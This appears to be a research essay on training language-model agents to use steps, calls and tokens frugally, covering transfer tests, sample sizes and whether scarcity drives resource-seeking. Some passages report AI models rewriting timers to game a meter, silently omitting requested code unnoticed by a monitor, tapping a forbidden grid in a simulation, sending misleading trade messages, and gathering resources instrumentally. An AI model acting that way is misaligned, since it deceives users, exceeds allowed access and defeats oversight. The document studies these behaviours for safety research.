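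An agent that has learned general frugality uses no more of any resource than the task needs, even when no cost is stated. The case for this account is that useless work uses up almost every kind of resource. A pointless search takes a call, tokens, time and perhaps money, so an agent that stops making pointless searches will do well whichever of these the developer counts.

An agent can also end up somewhere in between. The shield-collecting agent that Shah and colleagues trained, for example, didn't always prioritise shields over apples.

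### Why training rewards may not separate them

If two dispositions lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward. Shah and colleagues describe the general problem, in which two settings of a network's parameters do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the kinds of solution the network learns most readily and on chance factors such as its random starting values.

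Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

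Budgets can easily create the same ambiguity. Suppose the prompt states a step budget between 10 and 29, and the reward is 1 for success within budget and 0 otherwise. If a task needs 12 steps and the budget is 25, an agent that takes 12 steps and one that takes 24 both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour the frugal one. Varying the budget does help rule out a fixed habit, because an agent that always stops after 10 steps will fail the longer tasks. But it can't distinguish price response from meter-bound compliance, in which the agent limits only its steps, because every cost stated in training was in steps.

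A few episodes that distinguish the right disposition from the wrong one may help a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly increased how often Langosco and colleagues' agents went for it. But rare episodes have little effect on average reward. If two dispositions lead to different behaviour in only one episode in a hundred, an agent with the wrong one loses at most 0.01 of reward on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that a wrong goal can survive training that only approximately maximises average reward.

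Earlier training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach one object, or first one object and then another, and tested them on pairs of objects. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't have them. Similarly, a model that has had a lot of training in which only success was rewarded and tool calls were free might keep some of its old habits when a developer starts charging for the calls.

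Agents in the same experiment behaved fairly consistently outside training, which gives some reason to think that testing is worthwhile. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often for about 90% of held-out pairs. But these agents were small networks in simple mazes, and language models may differ.

### Six tests and their predictions

The table assumes an agent trained on step budgets stated in its prompt.

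| Test | Fixed habit | Meter-bound compliance | Price response | General frugality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New budget value | Same use at every value | Use follows the budget | Use follows the budget | Use rises only until the budget covers what the task needs |
| New kind of task, step budget stated | Low use, even if the task needs more | Saves steps when they are scarce | Saves steps when they are scarce | Uses what the new task needs |
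| New resource with a stated cost | Low use at any price | Ignores the price | Use falls as the price rises | Little waste at any price |
| No stated cost | Low use | May save steps but nothing else | Spends freely | Little waste |
| Generous budget on a task that rewards spending | Stops too soon | Spends more | Spends more | Spends more |
| Uncounted way to spend | Low use | Spends freely | Spends freely until someone states a cost | Little waste |

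New budget values and new tasks are the easiest tests, but a good result on them is mainly evidence that the agent hasn't just learned a fixed habit. Adding a new resource with a stated cost distinguishes meter-bound compliance from price response. Removing the stated cost, or leaving one resource uncounted, distinguishes price response from general frugality. This last distinction matters because a developer can rely on price response only for costs that someone remembers to state.

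The test with a generous budget helps distinguish frugality from using too little. It needs a task where extra resources clearly improve results, such as a research question that agents answer correctly 40% of the time with 10 searches and 80% with 30. An agent that stops at 10 searches when many more are available is doing the job badly.

Testing for waste also requires an estimate of how much each task needs. One way to get this is to run many attempts with several agents and find the lowest level of use at which they still succeed reliably. The success that used the least is a poor estimate, because it may have been a lucky guess.

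Some of the test tasks should need none of the resource. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables, in which the model had to ask the user for the values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It seemed to have learned to always ask at least one question, and a test in which every expression had one or two unknowns would have missed this.

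The test needs an uncounted resource that the agent can benefit from using. In Lamb and colleagues' step training, thinking didn't count towards the budget, but the larger model had a thinking allowance of only 768 tokens. A test of whether the model replaces steps with thinking should raise that allowance.

### What to compare the agent with

The most important control is the same model trained on the same tasks, with the same budget information in its prompts, but rewarded only for task success. Task training can change how much an agent uses by making it more competent, so comparing the two agents shows how much of the change is due to the budget reward.

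The untrained model should also take the tests, with the same stated prices. Some models already respond to prices, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when tools became more expensive in AllocBench's ball game. An untrained model may make more calls just because it makes more mistakes, so it is more useful to compare how much each agent's use changes when the price changes.

Another control is to remove any advice on saving, such as the instruction in Lamb and colleagues' call-budget prompt not to make a call "just in case". An agent might learn to follow such advice without learning to save when the advice is missing.

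Research on fine-tuning suggests this could happen. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied models trained on examples of a trait while the prompt asked for that trait. The models could show less of it when the prompt no longer asked for it, perhaps because they had learned it only as a response to the prompt. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the effect may not occur in reinforcement learning.

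*Inoculation Prompting*, another 2025 paper, has a simple model of this carry-over, in which a number *k* equals 1 when training changes the trait equally with and without the instruction. A similar ratio would be useful for frugality. If budget training reduces use by 8 calls when the agent is tested with the advice in its prompt and by 2 when tested without it, only a quarter of the saving carries over. Training another agent without the advice would show whether the reward alone is enough to teach saving.

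Prompts can also encourage spending. The general instructions in the same experiments told agents to look up each function's documentation before calling it, to explore some extra data in case they had missed something, and to verify everything before finishing. An agent that makes these calls when no cost is stated may just be following instructions. The test for waste should leave such instructions out, or count the calls they require as part of the task.

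### Measuring what the agent does by itself

To measure natural compliance, tests have to let agents exceed the budget, using simulated money if real money would be at risk. The tests still need a final limit, but it should be far above the budget. With a limit of 40 steps and a stated budget of 36, for example, an agent can exceed the budget by at most four steps, or about 11%, however little it has learned.

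The developer should log every resource the agent uses, including the ones training didn't count. K2-Horizon's knowledge-work specialist took fewer turns but generated more tokens, so someone who logged only turns would have concluded that it had become more frugal. The developer should also report success rates alongside these figures, in case the agent uses less by giving up.

An agent may also use too much because it can't estimate how much it will need. The models Lin and colleagues tested were poor at predicting their remaining use. An agent that expects to need 5 more calls but needs 15 will exceed its budget even if it weights cost heavily.

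Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of something if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, gets the model to do it. The developer could apply this test by giving the agent a running total of what it has used and a realistic estimate of how much each option will use. If the agent then stays within budget, it probably failed to do so before because it lacked this information.

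A simpler test requires no forecasting. The agent is given two functions that return the same data and is told that one costs 1 point and the other 5. If it reliably picks the cheaper one but overspends on whole tasks, poor forecasting or planning is the likely cause. If it picks the two equally often, the stated costs have little influence on its choice.

### A worked protocol: train on steps, test on calls

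AppWorld suits tests of a new resource because an agent there can take fewer steps without making fewer calls. The protocol could go as follows.

1. Train one group of agents to succeed within stated step budgets. Train a second group on task success alone, with the same prompts, and keep the untrained model as a third comparison.
2. Give all of them new tasks with no step budget and no advice on saving. In one condition, state no cost. In two others, state that a solved task scores 100 points and that each call takes off 1 point or 3 points.
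3. In a fourth condition, state a budget of 22 calls and measure natural compliance.
4. Let every episode run well past the budget, and record success, calls, steps and all tokens generated and read.

The agent should choose differently at the two prices. A call that raises the chance of success by two percentage points is worth making at 1 point but not at 3. If success is likely, a task that takes 20 calls is worth attempting at either price, since the calls cost 20 or 60 points in total.

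The budget of 22 calls comes from Lamb and colleagues' data. Their 9-billion-parameter agent trained on task success used 22 calls or fewer in about half its episodes, so it should start out meeting the budget about 50% of the time.

### How many episodes and training runs

Suppose step training raises compliance with the call budget from 50% to 60%. The number of independent episodes needed in each group is about

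n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so 390 per group is a sensible target. Detecting a rise from 50% to only 55% would take about 1,560 per group.

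Tests on small samples can easily mislead. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on failed training runs, mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

Lamb and colleagues ran 168 tasks four times each, or 672 episodes per budget. Four attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, so these episodes carry less information than 672 independent ones. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, they carry about as much as 269 independent episodes. They are equivalent to at least 390 only if the correlation is below about 0.24. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that accounts for this correlation by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts. Running every agent on the same tasks recovers some of the lost precision, because a paired comparison removes differences in task difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller,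 2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons.

Running all six tests against two controls means at least 12 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at 5% significance would be 46%. The developer should name the main comparison in advance or correct for the number of comparisons. Chandrahas's library can also make this correction.

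More episodes can't show whether another training run would give the same result. Lamb and colleagues' three Linear-Mag runs differ by up to ten points, which is as large as the effect in this example. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, can look like two different algorithms.

A spread of ten points across three runs suggests a standard deviation of about six. If compliance varies by the same amount between runs, detecting a ten-point difference requires six or seven training runs per group, and detecting a five-point difference requires more than twenty. Three runs can also agree by chance. On two of the eight simulated tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3.

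Spreading the episodes over more training runs gives a more precise estimate of a group's average compliance. One run with 672 independent episodes would leave a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points, while seven runs with 100 episodes each would reduce it to about 3. The main obstacle is the extra training that more runs require.

### Which results would favour each account

The figures below are invented, but they show the patterns to look for. The last column covers only tasks that need many calls.

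| Agent | Calls, no cost stated | Calls at 1 point | Calls at 3 points | Success on call-heavy tasks, no cost stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on success alone | 22 | 21 | 20 | 60% |
| Fixed habit | 14 | 14 | 14 | 30% |
| Meter-bound compliance | 22 | 21 | 20 | 60% |
| Price response | 22 | 17 | 12 | 60% |
| General frugality | 15 | 15 | 14 | 60% |

An agent with meter-bound compliance would make about as many calls as the success-trained control but might take far fewer steps. It could even make more calls than the control, since adding a speculative call to a group takes no extra step. Before concluding that an agent has meter-bound compliance, the developer should run the test with two equivalent functions, because an agent that can't forecast its calls would produce much the same figures.

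A fall in use as the price rises is evidence that the agent responds to price. In the table, the agent's calls fall by 10 when the stated cost goes from none to 3 points, while the control's fall by 2, so budget training accounts for the other 8. If the control's calls also fell by 10, the agent would still be responding to prices, but budget training wouldn't be the reason.

An agent with a fixed habit of making few calls and a generally frugal agent both show low use that hardly changes with the price. Their success rates on tasks that need many calls distinguish them, because the frugal agent makes the extra calls. Low call use is still evidence only about calls. If an agent made 15 calls instead of 22 but generated twice as many tokens to solve the same tasks, it would have replaced calls with tokens and would not be generally frugal.

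## What transfer tests have found

No published study seems to have tested one agent on all six tests. Several experiments cover parts of them, mostly the easier ones, where the budget or the task is new but the resource is the same one counted in training.

### New budget values

Lamb and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter agents on step budgets from 10 to 29 and tested them in AppWorld at 13 budgets from 4 to 36. Seven of these were new, some between the training budgets and some outside their range. At the new budgets, agents trained with the better rewards still had higher within-budget success and natural compliance than the untrained model or the agent trained on task success alone. The same was true of call budgets. The new token budgets all lay inside the training range, and the BabyAI tests used no new budgets.

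Higher compliance at larger budgets is weak evidence on its own that an agent adapts to its budget. An agent that always takes 12 steps meets every budget of 12 or more and breaks every smaller one, so its compliance rises with the budget even though its behaviour never changes. Step counts on ordinary AppWorld tasks are better evidence. They generally grew with the stated budget for the budget-trained agents, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed habit, but not for the agent trained on success alone. When overspending didn't count as failure, success also tended to rise with the number of steps, so the extra steps were probably not all wasted.

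Agents trained on call budgets fit this pattern less well, because they responded to task difficulty but hardly to the number of calls they were allowed. This could be general frugality, but the agents could also have been following the prompt's advice against unnecessary calls.

### Cost limits for simulated robots

Research on safe reinforcement learning has tested limits not used in training in more detail, although its costs are for unsafe behaviour rather than resource use. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to run between two boundaries or in a circle. A robot incurred costs for leaving the safe area or, in the running task, for going too fast. The researchers collected training data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested at 13 limits from 10 to 70. The table shows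 the average cost above the limit for the ten limits without training data.

| Task | CCPO | Limit as extra input, SAC | Limit as extra input, DDPG | Blend of two policies, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Car, circle | 1.5 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| Drone, circle | 0.5 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| Drone, run | 0.3 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 60.4 |
| Ant, run | 3.3 | 7.8 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

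The researchers combined three standard training algorithms, SAC, DDPG and TRPO, with a Lagrange multiplier. The SAC and DDPG versions received the limit as an extra input. The TRPO version mixed the actions of two policies, each trained at a single nearby limit. CCPO is the researchers' own method.

CCPO learns to estimate how much reward and cost each action leads to under any limit. It uses these estimates to calculate good actions for many limits, including those without data, and trains the policy to imitate them. This training covers the new limits, although only with calculated actions, so the policy's low overspending is not evidence that a policy trained at three limits will handle a fourth without such training.

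The versions with an extra input, which are closer to what Lamb and colleagues did, overspent much more. In the drone-circle task, the DDPG version exceeded its training limits by about as much as it exceeded new ones, so the new values weren't the main problem. Yao and colleagues think three training limits were too few for these policies to learn to tell limits apart.

The language-model agents were trained on six budgets, saw their remaining budget after every turn, and had already learned what numbers mean. Any of these advantages could explain why they coped better than these robots.

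Another approach learns from recorded episodes. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy that predicts the next action from the reward and cost still to come in the episode. At test time, the developer sets a target for each. The policy's cost followed the target at new values and stayed within the limit. When the target rose above the highest cost in the recordings, the policy's cost levelled off. This may have happened because the policy had no higher-cost episodes to learn from, rather than because it had learned to be frugal. At such high limits, a simpler imitation method's cost rose sharply in one task, and its reward fell in others.

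Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* why policies of this kind can break limits. The policies are trained to match a target cost, whereas a limit only requires them to stay within it. They can also miss the target badly if few recorded episodes combine the requested reward with the requested cost. If such episodes make up at least a fraction α of the data, and an episode lasts H steps, the bound on the error is proportional to (1/α + 2)H². Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bracketed term from 12 to 102.

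A developer who asks for high reward at a very low cost may be asking for a combination that never appears in the data. Training language models with budgets could have a similar weakness when the budgets are very tight, since few training rollouts succeed under them.

### New prices

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested prices instead of limits. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, to handle ambiguous questions. One example is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or women's team. The model could give its best guess, answer several interpretations at once, or ask a clarifying question first.

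The reward was

accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The prompt gave both prices. A clarifying question is therefore worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than α points. During training, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The researchers sampled many conversations at each pair of prices, then fine-tuned the model on the ones that used the most rewarding approach.

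The table shows how often the trained model and two untrained Gemini models asked a question or gave several answers as the price of each action rose.

| Model | Asks a question, α = 0, 2, 20 | Gives several answers, β = 0.1, 0.7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 24%, 34%, 50% | 24%, 22%, 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, untrained | 34%, 30%, 22% | 67%, 65%, 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55%, 43%, 18% | 29%, 15%, 9% |

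Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as they became more expensive. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, but it cut back less than the trained model did. Both are old models, and current ones may respond better without special training.

At prices between those used in training, the model asked clarifying questions and gave several answers at rates between those for the neighbouring prices. Its individual decisions were worse than these averages suggest. The researchers estimated the best approach to each question at each price. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether a clarifying question was worthwhile, the model made the right change in 45% of cases on one dataset and 62% on the other. When raising β from 0.1 to 5 changed whether several answers were worthwhile, it made the right change in only 9% and 14% of cases, respectively.

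The model had therefore learned more than a fixed habit. However, it had trained on both prices, so it could have learned either separate rules for questions and words or a general ability to weigh costs. Testing it on a third cost, such as a charge for each second of waiting, would have helped to distinguish the two.

### New tasks

Lamb and colleagues also tested their AppWorld agents on tasks unlike those in training, without retraining them. The first test used 417 harder AppWorld tasks, including some with apps the agents hadn't seen. The second used ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. In both tests and at both model sizes, agents trained with the better rewards generally solved more tasks within budget, and complied more often, than the untrained model or the agent trained on success alone.

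On the harder AppWorld tasks, the 9B model's within-budget success kept rising as the budget grew past 29 steps, the largest budget used in training. On ASTRA, success rose with the budget at first and then levelled off. Gate-Neg again generally had the highest compliance.

ASTRA's subject matter differs from AppWorld's, but Lamb and colleagues made the two tests more alike by replacing ASTRA's usual structured tool calls with AppWorld's Python interface and keeping the instructions as similar as they could. Both tests used step budgets, with the same wording and the same advice on saving steps. The agents therefore had to apply a familiar way of saving steps to new tasks. The budgets were mostly new too, because they ranged from 2 to 14 steps and the smallest training budget was 10.

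The published results for these two tests cover success and compliance, but not how many steps the agents took. An agent that had only learned to finish in fewer steps, whatever the budget, would also comply more often than the controls at tight budgets. Step training carries over to similar work, but these two tests alone can't rule out that kind of fixed habit. The step counts on ordinary AppWorld tasks are better evidence against it.

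Other experiments suggest that transfer weakens as tasks become less alike. L1 followed stated lengths less accurately outside maths. Wang and Xu's model learned patience in the ball game but lost it when maths problems replaced the balls, although the purchasing decision was the same. If a change of presentation can undo the saving, it may well also be lost when the resource changes.

### A different resource

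The closest evidence on other resources comes from Lamb and colleagues' step-trained agents, which grouped their calls. At a budget of 10, they made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about one for the agent trained on success alone.

Grouping calls is often good planning. If an agent needs a friend's phone number, today's calendar and a bank balance, and none of these depends on the others, it can fetch all three in one block, which takes one step instead of three. The model also processes the conversation once instead of three times, which saves tokens and probably time.

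Grouping calls into one step can also shift use to a resource that the budget doesn't count. Suppose the agent needs one of three functions and doesn't know which. If it looks them up one at a time and the second is right, it uses two steps and two calls. Looking up all three together takes one step and three calls. The grouped lookup uses less of a step budget, although it makes an unnecessary call.

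In BabyAI, an agent can save turns by putting several moves into one turn, but it gets no new view of the grid until they are finished. The turn budget does not count this drawback. One agent with a budget of seven turns planned a route and put the seven-move trip to the second door into a single turn. Its plan was right, so it completed the mission in four turns.

Lamb and colleagues don't report the total number of calls alongside the calls-per-step figures, so it is unclear which kind of grouping was more common. The figures also include only episodes that finished within budget. An agent that makes one call per step is more likely to exceed a tight budget, which removes its episode from the average. Some of the increase in grouping at tight budgets could therefore come from excluding these episodes.

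The choice of control also affects how large the change looks. With a budget of 15 steps, the averages were:

| Agent | Calls per step |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.45 |
| Trained on task success alone | 1.03 |
| Gate | 1.73 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1.63 |
| Dual | 1.76 |

Agents trained with budget rewards made 0.6 to 0.7 more calls per step than the agent trained on success alone, but only 0.2 to 0.3 more than the untrained model. Training on success alone had almost eliminated the grouping of calls. The general instructions to write small chunks of code, which conflict with the budget advice, may have contributed.

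That advice, given to every agent, included the warning that "making one call per step wastes budget", so the agents didn't have to discover grouping for themselves, though the budget rewards made them more likely to use it. The prompt also included the rule that only code blocks counted towards the budget. An agent that weighs every stated cost would therefore have the same reason to group calls as one that cares only about steps. A generally frugal agent would also group independent calls, to avoid re-reading. The calls-per-step figures are consistent with all three explanations.

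No published study appears to have trained an agent to limit its use of one resource and then tested it on another. Lamb and colleagues gave each agent a single resource to manage, and left budgets that combine several resources to future work. Testing their existing step, call and token agents under each other's budgets would be a first step, and would need no further training.

An agent could also fail such a test because it misjudged how much another unit of the resource would help. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studied agents that had to decide whether more information was worth its cost. Even in simple settings, neither prompting nor reinforcement learning produced the best decisions. Giving the agents estimates of what they were uncertain about improved the balance between cost and performance, and reinforcement learning worked notably better with these estimates than without them.

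The evidence so far doesn't show whether agents respond to the price of a resource or only comply with the meter they trained under. They respond to the amounts of resources they trained on, but nobody has shown that they respond to other amounts.

### No stated cost

Lamb and colleagues stated a budget in all of their tests, so the results don't show whether the agents would still save without one. The nearest evidence comes from reasoning models trained with a length penalty that their prompts never mentioned. In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems with Arora and Zanette's length penalty, then looked for side effects on other kinds of tasks.

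One test gave the model a text of 2,500 tokens with a single spelling mistake ("independant") and asked it to count the mistakes. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time, but after 100 steps of training with the penalty, this fell to 84%. In half of its wrong answers, the trained model decided at the start to judge whole paragraphs at once, then reported no mistakes. Asking it to work step by step brought back the original method, so the training had changed which method the model chose without removing its ability to use the slower one.

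The result is based on one text and about 100 attempts per model. At that sample size, a drop of ten percentage points is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance. The comparison was with the original model, so the maths training itself, rather than the length penalty, might have caused some of the drop.

In a second test, the model had to edit existing code by moving one function out of a class and returning the complete revised program. After a longer run with a stronger penalty, the model did much worse on two of the tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It usually made the requested change but often stopped writing near where the function had been, leaving out the unchanged code that followed.

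When the researchers then reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, performance recovered completely. The model had apparently been leaving out text it could treat as already known to the user, while still making the necessary changes. But the user had asked for the whole program, and a program with missing functions may not run. A second language model that read the first model's reasoning couldn't detect the decision to leave code out.

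Both results look like a fixed habit. The model generated fewer tokens on unfamiliar work, even when no cost was stated and the task needed more. A generally frugal agent would have checked every word and returned the complete program. The habit did depend somewhat on the task, since the model kept writing when a later edit required it. The tests measured only token use, which training had penalised, so they don't show whether the habit extends to other resources.

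A fixed habit is also the expected result of this training, because the prompts gave the model no price or budget to respond to. Kimi K2.5's developers had to guard against a similar habit in models trained at one tight token limit. Agents trained on varied, stated budgets might instead return to spending freely when no budget is stated, or fall back on the budget that was most common in training.

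The side effects were small in ordinary conversation. On 100 requests from real users, a language-model judge found little difference between a model trained with the penalty and one trained without it in invented facts, confused answers, hostile tone, or too much or too little information. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the overall refusal rates of three penalised models changed little, but more of their refusals were terse and fewer included an explanation.

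The same experiments also tested whether written reasoning reveals why a model chose its answer. When a hint added to a multiple-choice question changed the answer, models trained with a stronger length penalty more often gave the hint as their reason. Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but they looked for words from the hint, which also counts reasoning that mentions the hint and then dismisses it. The result depends on what counts as acknowledging the hint, the models were small, and the researchers couldn't explain the increase.

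### The meter itself

An agent can also lower a meter's reading without saving anything. In documented cases, language models have extended a time limit or rewritten a timer instead of making their code run faster. An agent that did this would pass a test based only on the reading. The meter should therefore run in software that the agent can't edit, and the developer should compare its readings with a separate record, such as the provider's bill.

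## Whether scarcity teaches an agent to seek more

An agent that is short of calls can use fewer, but it may also be able to get more, for instance by asking for a larger budget. Training with costs could discourage or encourage this. Much depends on whether the cost applies when the agent obtains a resource or only when it uses it.

### Why a charge should restrain gathering

If gathering a resource carries a penalty, it is worthwhile only when the task needs that resource, so training discourages needless gathering in every episode where it happens.

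In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) formally model when an agent takes resources. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and the resources determine which actions it can take. Its score is the total value it places on the regions' final states.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens to one region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan there that yields new resources and returns any it borrowed, like building a solar panel that generates more energy than was used to build it. If the agent can spare what the plan borrows, taking the new resources is at least as good as leaving them. If the new resources also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without taking resources from the region, every best plan takes some.

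The agent might instead lose something by disturbing the region. If it can lose at most Δu there, every best plan still takes resources when they raise the score elsewhere by more than Δu. A charge for obtaining resources has the same effect as this loss. The agent takes the resources when the gain is larger than the charge and leaves them alone when the gain is smaller. Even a tiny charge therefore deters the agent from gathering resources that don't raise its score.

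A toy version of the model shows the limits of charging an agent for gathering resources. The agent can burn a bit in the neglected region to get one unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere, which earns a point. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all of the region's bits or all but one. Now suppose that burning a bit also loses the agent 0.1 points. With only three zeros to change, the agent burns three bits and stops, for a net gain of 2.7 points. With thousands of zeros, it still burns almost all of the region's bits. A charge discourages an agent from gathering more than its task can use, so it does little to restrain an agent whose task can always use more.

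The model assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that it can't predict when a more limited agent would start behaving this way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but suggests that it may predict little because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. This objection applies less to a metered resource, since a budget of twelve calls is larger than a budget of ten.

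### Why a tight budget rewards getting more

In the example of easy and hard tasks, an average limit of 7 calls per task had a shadow price of 1/16, because 16 more calls solve one more hard task. An action that adds 8 calls to the shared allowance is therefore worth 8/16, or 0.5, and the agent gains by taking it whenever it costs less than that. If requesting the calls costs 0.2, each request yields a net gain of 0.3.

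The incentive disappears once the budget is large enough. The agent needs an average of 10 calls to solve everything, and it reaches that average by requesting eight more in 37.5% of episodes. After that, the shadow price is zero and another request only loses 0.2. Similarly, the search agent that Liu and colleagues tested hardly searched more when its cap rose, so a larger cap would have been worth little to it.

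A hard cap produces sharper incentives. A hard task takes 16 calls, so an agent with a cap of 7 gains nothing from eight extra calls but can solve the task with nine extra.

Whether training reinforces such an action also depends on how the developer writes the reward. The usual Lagrangian reward is success minus a penalty for every call. Raising the agent's limit doesn't change the penalty for its calls in that episode, so requesting a higher limit doesn't directly increase the reward. The request can increase the reward if only calls beyond the allowance are penalised, as LACONIC does for tokens, or if going over budget cancels the reward, as under Gate.

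For scarcity to teach an agent to seek more, the agent must also be able to enlarge its budget during training. Lamb and colleagues gave their agents a fixed budget in each episode, so the agents had no chance to learn that asking for more can increase reward. The results are therefore not evidence of what agents learn when asking does increase reward.

### Charging for spending, obtaining or holding

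The next table shows the net gain from eight extra calls under the average limit of 7, if getting them is otherwise free. The last row assumes the agent holds unused calls for ten turns.

| Charge | Agent uses all eight at once | Agent uses none |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | 0 |
| 0.02 per call spent | +0.34 | 0 |
| 0.02 per call obtained | +0.34 | −0.16 |
| 0.002 per call for each turn held | +0.50 | −0.16 |

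Charging the agent for each call it uses makes the extra calls less valuable, but the agent can still hold calls it has no use for without being charged. This charge would have to reach 1/16 per call to remove the incentive to get more calls, and hard tasks would then not be worth attempting. Charging 1/16 for each call obtained also removes the incentive, but it doesn't affect the seven calls the agent already has.

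Charging an agent for holding resources targets hoarding. The agent incurs no charge if it obtains calls and uses them immediately, so the charge does little to stop it from asking for more whenever it has work to do. This kind of charge suits resources that are a burden or a risk while idle, such as reserved processors or access to private files.

If a developer charges an agent for obtaining calls but refunds the full charge for any it doesn't use, the agent loses nothing by obtaining more than it needs.

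These charges cover only the resources that a developer has listed. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a broader penalty, based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Picking up a useful resource could incur this penalty even if the developer hadn't listed it. In small grid worlds, agents trained this way still did their tasks and avoided side effects that the designers hadn't specified. The penalty doesn't measure how much of a resource the agent uses, so a developer would still need a budget to limit that.

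### What agents learned when keys were scarce

The maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is the clearest case of an agent that trained with scarce keys and then gathered more than it needed when tested with plenty. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. Keys limited its reward in these mazes, much as a tight budget does, because each extra key opened another chest.

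The study doesn't report how many surplus keys the agent collected. Average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but this doesn't measure the waste, because mazes with fewer chests may also have offered less reward.

The agent lost almost nothing by collecting surplus keys. Its training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 50 steps reduced the value of a later chest by only about 5%. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a useful resource is scarce and collecting it carries almost no penalty. It doesn't test whether charging the agent for each key would have prevented the habit.

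*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested whether some experience of plenty would prevent it. The researchers mixed mazes that had 3 keys and 10 chests with mazes that had 10 keys and 3 chests, and varied the share of mazes with plentiful keys from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents kept doing badly in the mazes with plentiful keys until these made up about 10% of the mix. A smaller share was enough in another maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was usually on a dish. There, the cheese had to be away from the dish in only 1% of mazes.

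The researchers also tried methods that choose training mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When software calculated the best score exactly, one such method worked at every share they tested above zero. When the method estimated the best score from earlier attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the key mazes. With so few chests, agents rarely achieved a high score by chance, so the estimates were too low. A developer training a language model usually doesn't know the best possible score either.

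These agents were small networks that learned everything from the game. A language model already has a concept of enough, and if its prompt mentions three chests, it can work out that it needs three keys. But it may not act on that knowledge. The models in AllocBench, for example, bought tools too early even though they could see their remaining budget. The mazes show how scarcity could produce a habit of gathering, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in language models.

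### Scarcity and language-model agents

Some experiments test language models in scenarios where resources are scarce, without having trained them under scarcity. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation in which four agents drew power from a shared battery and could also tap a forbidden grid. When the battery ran out after one round, three of the four went straight to the grid. But in another run, an agent with relatively high power decided to tap the grid on its first turn to gain an early advantage, so scarcity wasn't the only motive. A scenario about survival may also encourage this behaviour.

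*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that trading agents low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misleading or otherwise misaligned message. When other models judged the messages, the odds ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4, and the data were also consistent with no effect. The agents might have misstated facts to obtain stock, or they might just have checked their facts less carefully under pressure.

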